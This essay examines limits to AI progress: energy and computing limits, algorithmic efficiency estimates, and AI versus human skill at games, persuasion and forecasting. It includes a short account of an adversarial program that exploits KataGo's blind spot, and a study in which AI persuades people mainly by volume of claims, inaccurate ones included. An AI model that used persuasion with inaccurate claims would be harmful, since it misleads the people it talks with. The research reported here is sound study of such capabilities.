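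Colder chips would not help much on Earth. The minimum energy for computing falls with the temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the chip saved. Reversible computing might help, because Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. A computer that could run every step backwards could in theory use less energy. Forethought mentions reversible computing as a way past its limit, but does not count it.

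Known technology could deliver only about two of the six orders of magnitude. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that current types of chips could become about 200 times more efficient. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) also expected hardware to improve by no more than two orders of magnitude within 15 years, because they saw no real successor to the transistor.

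### Is a brain more efficient than a chip?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, only five times as many as a chip that does 10^13 FLOP per joule. Such a chip would need 100 watts to match the brain's speed.

Allyn-Feuer, a bioinformatician, and Sanders, a semiconductor physicist at OpenAI, reach a very different result. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second and that 2023 hardware was about five orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the brain. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, matching a brain would take 10 to 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

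The Landauer limit gives a reason to doubt the top of their range. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough energy for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. With Forethought's figure of 10 erasures per operation, the brain could do at most 7 × 10^20 operations of this kind a second. A rate of 10^21 would exceed the limit, and 10^20 would be within a factor of seven of it. Carlsmith uses the same kind of reasoning to set an upper bound on the brain's computation, though he doesn't consider it conclusive. A computer might need many operations to imitate something that a molecule does without erasing anything. But a machine needs to imitate such details only if thinking depends on them, and the simulated fruit fly found its way to a smell with two short equations per neuron.

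Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are very unsure how much computation AGI requires. They give an 80% chance that the amount is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. They agree that AGI is possible, but they give a less than 1% chance that machines will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043.

The difference in energy use is much larger for learning than for running. A brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules in thirty years, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, training Grok 4 would have taken at least 14 million kilowatt-hours, 2,500 times as much. This is because training took 500 times as many operations as the brain performs in thirty years, and each operation took 5 times as much energy.

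Counting FLOP also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data. Carlsmith warns that a machine needs enough of both before its arithmetic is of any use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

### More chips and more sunlight

The last part of Forethought's estimate concerns electricity. Data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. Raising this share a hundredfold would bring it to between 10 and 30%. Forethought then assumes that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Multiplying the two factors gives 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to five.

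Generating 3,000 times as much electricity as today is physically possible, but it is hard to imagine anyone wanting to do it. The world now generates about 3.5 terawatts on average, so the total would be roughly 10^16 watts. With panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity, people would have to cover more than half the Earth's surface, including much of the oceans. Collecting sunlight in space accounts for the further nine orders of magnitude, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. Astronomers know the sun's output well, so this limit is the best founded number in the note, though it is also the most remote from anything engineers could build.

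### How fast software is improving

If software can improve by twelve orders of magnitude, how quickly are developers making those improvements? Researchers usually measure the pace by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a given level of performance. They call this algorithmic progress, although it includes gains from better data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls two- to sixfold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates a yearly reduction of about sixfold, or ninefold when it follows only the most efficient models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the literature in February 2026 and found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess is tenfold, including gains from the training that turns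 a text predictor into a reasoning model, but he says that figure could easily change.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest recent figure. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. A commenter on its LessWrong version objects that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

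A much lower figure comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which counts only improvements to the learning algorithm itself.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in training compute | Years to gain 12 orders at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 40 to 15 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 15 |
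| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 12 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 10 to 7 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, learning algorithms alone | About 1.3-fold | 105 |

The last column is calculated by assuming a constant rate, which nobody has reason to expect over twelve orders of magnitude. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that software improvements make running a trained model, as opposed to training one, about three times more efficient each year, after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between companies.

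### Where the gains came from

An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern network one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same error. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move away from an older kind of network called the LSTM, increased efficiency 7.9 times, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

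Scale made the difference. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM from 2017 onward. In the experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the networks got better, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was about 77-fold for the largest runs of 2017. By their reconstruction, all the gains combined came to a factor of 3,360 by 2023. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the 2022 rule for balancing network size and data accounts for another 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

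If that is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was one old invention bringing larger gains as developers bought more chips. Software gains would then depend partly on hardware, so adding the orders of magnitude from each, as Forethought does, may overstate the total for anyone who can't also increase computing power. But the evidence is thin. Ho points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23.

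He also thinks better data explains a large part of the progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at a tenfold gain per year it should be a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. One way to improve data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But the teacher has to be trained first, so distillation saves compute only on the smaller model.

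*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that present methods are much closer to their ceiling than the fast rate of progress suggests. Apart from the transformer and its correct settings, it attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018 to learning algorithms. Many other savings come from fitting the software to the chips. These savings are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't be shorter than one bit.

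The post checks this against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting software to chips and 8 from better data. This split is a guess by someone who reports never having trained a language model.

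The post argues for a low ceiling on language models, but not on learning itself. It predicts that a different kind of AI will eventually replace them and will need very little compute to reach AGI. Someone can therefore believe that language models have only one or two orders of magnitude left to gain and still agree with Forethought that a better learner could gain many more.

### Why a trillion times the compute is not a trillion times the ability

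Twelve orders of magnitude is a factor of a trillion, but it does not make a machine a trillion times more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats ability as rising with the logarithm of compute:

ability = 0.168 × ln(compute) + software quality

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points, whether from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP or from 10^26 to 10^27. A trillionfold increase adds 4.6 points. Better software has recently added about 0.3 points a year, so 4.6 points is roughly fifteen years of software progress at that pace. As with Elo ratings, only differences on this scale are meaningful, so we can't use it to work out how many times more able the later model would be.

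Davidson and colleagues express potential efficiency gains as jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In recent years, each such jump has taken a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that pattern continues far enough, their twelve orders of magnitude of software improvement would amount to about four such jumps, and six orders of magnitude from chip technology would add another two.

A model's error in predicting text shows the same flattening. Gundlach and colleagues assume that 1.9 units of error per token will always remain, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. Suppose a model has an error of 2.5, and each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the remaining error above 1.9. A thousandfold increase lowers the error to 2.11, and a trillionfold increase lowers it to 1.91, less than a quarter below the starting error. The last small reductions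 may still be valuable, because they may require a model to follow a proof or work out a character's motives, and the error alone doesn't measure what those skills are worth.

More computation also does not guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 learned from more data in its first stage of training than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The title of an Epoch AI article, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, states that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Effective compute is meant to correct for such differences in method, but researchers can calculate it only from the performance of finished models. They cannot yet measure the performance of machines far beyond present ones, so a forecast of twelve more orders of magnitude is mainly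 an estimate of how much more efficiently developers could reproduce today's results, and a much weaker guide to what they could achieve with the resources saved.

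## How far above human level performance can go: board games, persuasion and forecasting

What developers could achieve with a trillion times the effective compute depends on the task, because on some tasks the best people already perform about as well as possible. Board games are the easiest place to measure how far people are from the limit, because the rules never change and researchers know what perfect play is for a few games.

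### Noughts and crosses and draughts

No machine can beat a child who plays noughts and crosses perfectly, because the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that it also ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. They started from the end of the game and worked out the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forward from the opening until enough lines of play had reached those positions to prove the draw. The project took 18 years, and its program, Chinook, can no longer lose.

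Marion Tinsley, the best human player, came close to this limit, losing fewer than ten serious games in about forty years. In 1992 he beat an earlier version of Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In their 1994 rematch, they drew all six games they played before illness forced him to withdraw.

A player who never loses can still improve by winning more often against weaker opponents. A program that only secures a draw may draw even with a beginner, while a better one would set traps that beginners fall into. Schaeffer's proof that checkers is a draw with perfect play puts no limit on that skill.

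### Chess

Nobody has solved chess, so we can only compare players with one another. The Elo system predicts the average score per game that a player should expect, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2,882 in 2014, the highest any human has had. The strongest chess programs are rated about 3,600. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.6 points in 100 games against such a program, or roughly three draws and 97 losses. This estimate is rough because the programs' ratings come mostly from games against each other, and few games connect their scale to the human one.

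Frequent draws make it hard to measure how much further chess programs could improve. Most experts believe that chess, like draughts, is a draw with perfect play, and the best programs already draw most of their games with each other from the normal starting position. A perfect player that won 2 games out of 100 against today's best program and drew the rest would score 51%, a lead of only seven rating points. Testers now often start games from unbalanced positions to get more decisive results, so the measured gaps between programs depend partly on which positions the testers choose.

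Chess endgames show how far people are from perfect play when they need a win. Researchers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. In one of these positions, the stronger side can force checkmate but needs 549 moves, a sequence no human player could find at the board.

### Go

Go players, unlike chess players, can measure a difference in strength in handicap stones. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game starts, and the difference is the number of stones needed to make the game even. A professional might give a casual club player nine stones. Before computers became strong at Go, professionals often guessed that they would need about three or perhaps four stones against a perfect player.

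Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. A year later the company rated AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Master, about 1,100 Elo points higher and said it could give the earlier version a three-stone handicap. In 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, a two-stone handicap and won. If the professionals guessed the distance between the best human and perfect play correctly, programs had covered at least half of it by then. But none of those professionals had played a perfect opponent, so the distance could be larger.

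The same gap in skill can therefore look large or small depending on the unit. A lead of 1,100 Elo points, which predicts that the stronger player will score 99.8% of the points, sounds enormous, but a three-stone handicap sounds modest because amateurs at the same club may differ by more.

Even a program far above human level may have weaknesses. In 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won over 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it easily. Its main method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

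KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. In 2024 the researchers tested this defence and two others. Each gave some protection against the known attacks, but newly trained opponents still won. A rating measures results against ordinary opponents, so a program can be rated far above every human and still lose to someone who has studied its mistakes.

### The claim that people are near the limit

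The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that chess is a misleading guide to other work. They think machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that speed does not matter in most areas. They believe many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit.

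They made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Critics responded quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts the forecasting and persuasion predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that such claims about its limits will be irrelevant. But self-improvement can't remove a limit that comes from randomness, and experiments are needed to find out whether people are close to such a limit.

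### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. In their first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

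The researchers gave the humans strong incentives and, in most groups, time to prepare. Top performers could win £1,000. The "selected laypeople" were the best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

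| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see its instructions and what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

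The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write messages of about the same length as theirs, at about the same speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups and AI versions, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness well, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

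These results suggest that the AI won by saying more in the same time, not by arguing better than the debaters message for message. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted speed as a human limitation but expected it to matter in few fields, and typed persuasion turns out to be one of them. The study may have slowed people somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

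In the study's fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already responded to similar evidence from an older test, in which AI persuaded people to give up £20 for charity. They wrote that people often donate voluntarily, so such tests don't show that AI can persuade anyone to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus. Their prediction about self-interest could therefore still be right, but the broader idea behind it, that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, doesn't fit the results.

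Nobody knows how much more persuasive AI could become. One limit may be how long its effects last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The experiments involved strangers exchanging text, so they don't show whether AI would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or a skilled speaker in the same room.

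### Forecasting

Forecasters state probabilities, and researchers often grade them with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If an event has a probability p given everything anyone could know about it, a forecast f will on average score

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and averages a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 80% averages 0.22. The 0.21 is irreducible error, and the extra 0.01 is the second forecaster's own error. Researchers see only the total, so a score alone doesn't tell them how close a forecaster is to perfection.

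Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, compared teams of its top forecasters with teams of the best AI programs in four successive quarters, up to mid-2025. According to its synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the humans won each time, though their narrowest win could have been due to chance. In October 2025, superforecasters, the most accurate people in the field, averaged a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a separate test, compared with 0.101 for the best language model.

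The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had data suggesting that AI would reach parity around November 2026. In July 2026 it announced that AI had probably reached parity already, meaning that the scores no longer differed by more than chance could explain.

Two months later, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants could revise their forecasts, and those who stayed closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning program, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand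 dollars on it.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the ranking suggests. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its scoring rewards those who can constantly check the news on every question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The Cup also covers only four months, and one human forecaster quoted by Hindustan Times thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years.

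Experts consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* believed that AI still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

The forecasting prediction has not clearly failed so far. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, including teams with automated tools, and matching them is compatible with that. The human standard is rising too. In one experiment with 991 people, help from an older language model made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. The clearest difference at present is in cost. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

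If people already forecast about as well as anyone can, AI forecasting scores should soon level off around the human level. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, examines Daniel Reeves's case for this view. Reeves cites a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets, where people bet on events, had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for sports results and 6% less for film revenues. The models may already have captured most of what anyone could predict.

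Alexander answers that a small percentage difference can reflect a large gain in knowledge. In the same study, a model that used both teams' records beat one that used only which team was at home by just 0.8 percentage points. The markets beat the better model by another 0.4 points, half as large a gain. Sports leagues also try to keep their matches unpredictable, so matches are a poor guide to other events. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

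### Weather

Weather forecasting has a real limit because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow until they swamp the forecast. If an error doubles every two days and ruins the forecast once it is 100 times its original size, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting data would add less than seven days.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. Hindustan Times puts the limit at about 15 days, after which forecasts become random. A more intelligent system could make forecasts cheaper and more accurate within that limit, but it couldn't predict whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon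 next year.

Politics may have chaotic parts too, such as an election decided by one candidate's illness. But nobody has well-tested equations for politics from which to calculate a limit on how far ahead it can be forecast. Among human forecasters, skill can extend the useful range. A 2015 study by psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

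### How wide is the human range?

If the best people are only slightly more capable than average ones, a machine that reaches the average may soon pass the best. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a line on which a mouse and a chimpanzee are far apart, while an ordinary person and Einstein are very close together. Scott Alexander (2017) explains in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that the line places people close together because human brains have similar structures and numbers of neurons, and because evolution needed far more time to get from mice to chimpanzees than to produce the differences between people.

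Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs also improved gradually before AlphaGo. If Yudkowsky's view were right, both should have crossed the human range much faster. Alexander had found that view convincing until he saw these data, which the AI researcher Katja Grace collected.

Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations make some people's brains work less well than others. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but this doesn't show how hard the machine is to improve. Alexander thought this left too much unexplained and considered several other possibilities:

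- Chess may use the brain very inefficiently, as if someone had built a slow calculator inside a video game on a powerful computer. Good players would then be those who can use more of the brain's real capacity. But driving relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved for, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.
- Machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average falls within the human range.
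- The human range may really be very wide. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume varied from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference almost as large as the one between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's. Alexander calls brain size a very weak guide to intelligence.

The choice of unit explains part of the disagreement. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared human abilities that have natural units, such as running speed and memory span. He found that the best performers were seldom more than two or three times as good as the worst, leaving out the rarest extremes. Contests magnify small differences. A sprinter who is consistently 5% faster than a rival wins nearly every race, and an Elo-style rating based on those races would put the two very far apart. The human range can therefore be narrow, as Yudkowsky argues, or wide, as Grace argues, depending on the unit.

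Recent machines have crossed the human range faster in some fields. In 2021 an AI debating system could not match professional debaters, and five years later language models persuaded people more effectively than world champions did. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% within about six months. These times also depend on how much money and computing power companies spend, so they aren't enough to measure how wide the human range is.

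Some people in online debates defend the narrow range with an argument from physics. They say that brains already compute nearly as efficiently as their energy supply allows, so no person can be more than about ten times as intelligent as another, and the real differences are probably closer to a factor of two. They expect looser limits for machines, which can use more energy. The argument depends on a very high estimate of how much the brain computes. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is almost six orders of magnitude below the limit Forethought calculated, so physics would allow much larger differences between brains.

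Chess shows that a machine can surpass the best humans at one skill without using more power than a human brain. A commenter on Alexander's 2017 post pointed out that a program on an ordinary phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, and that a phone uses less power than his brain.
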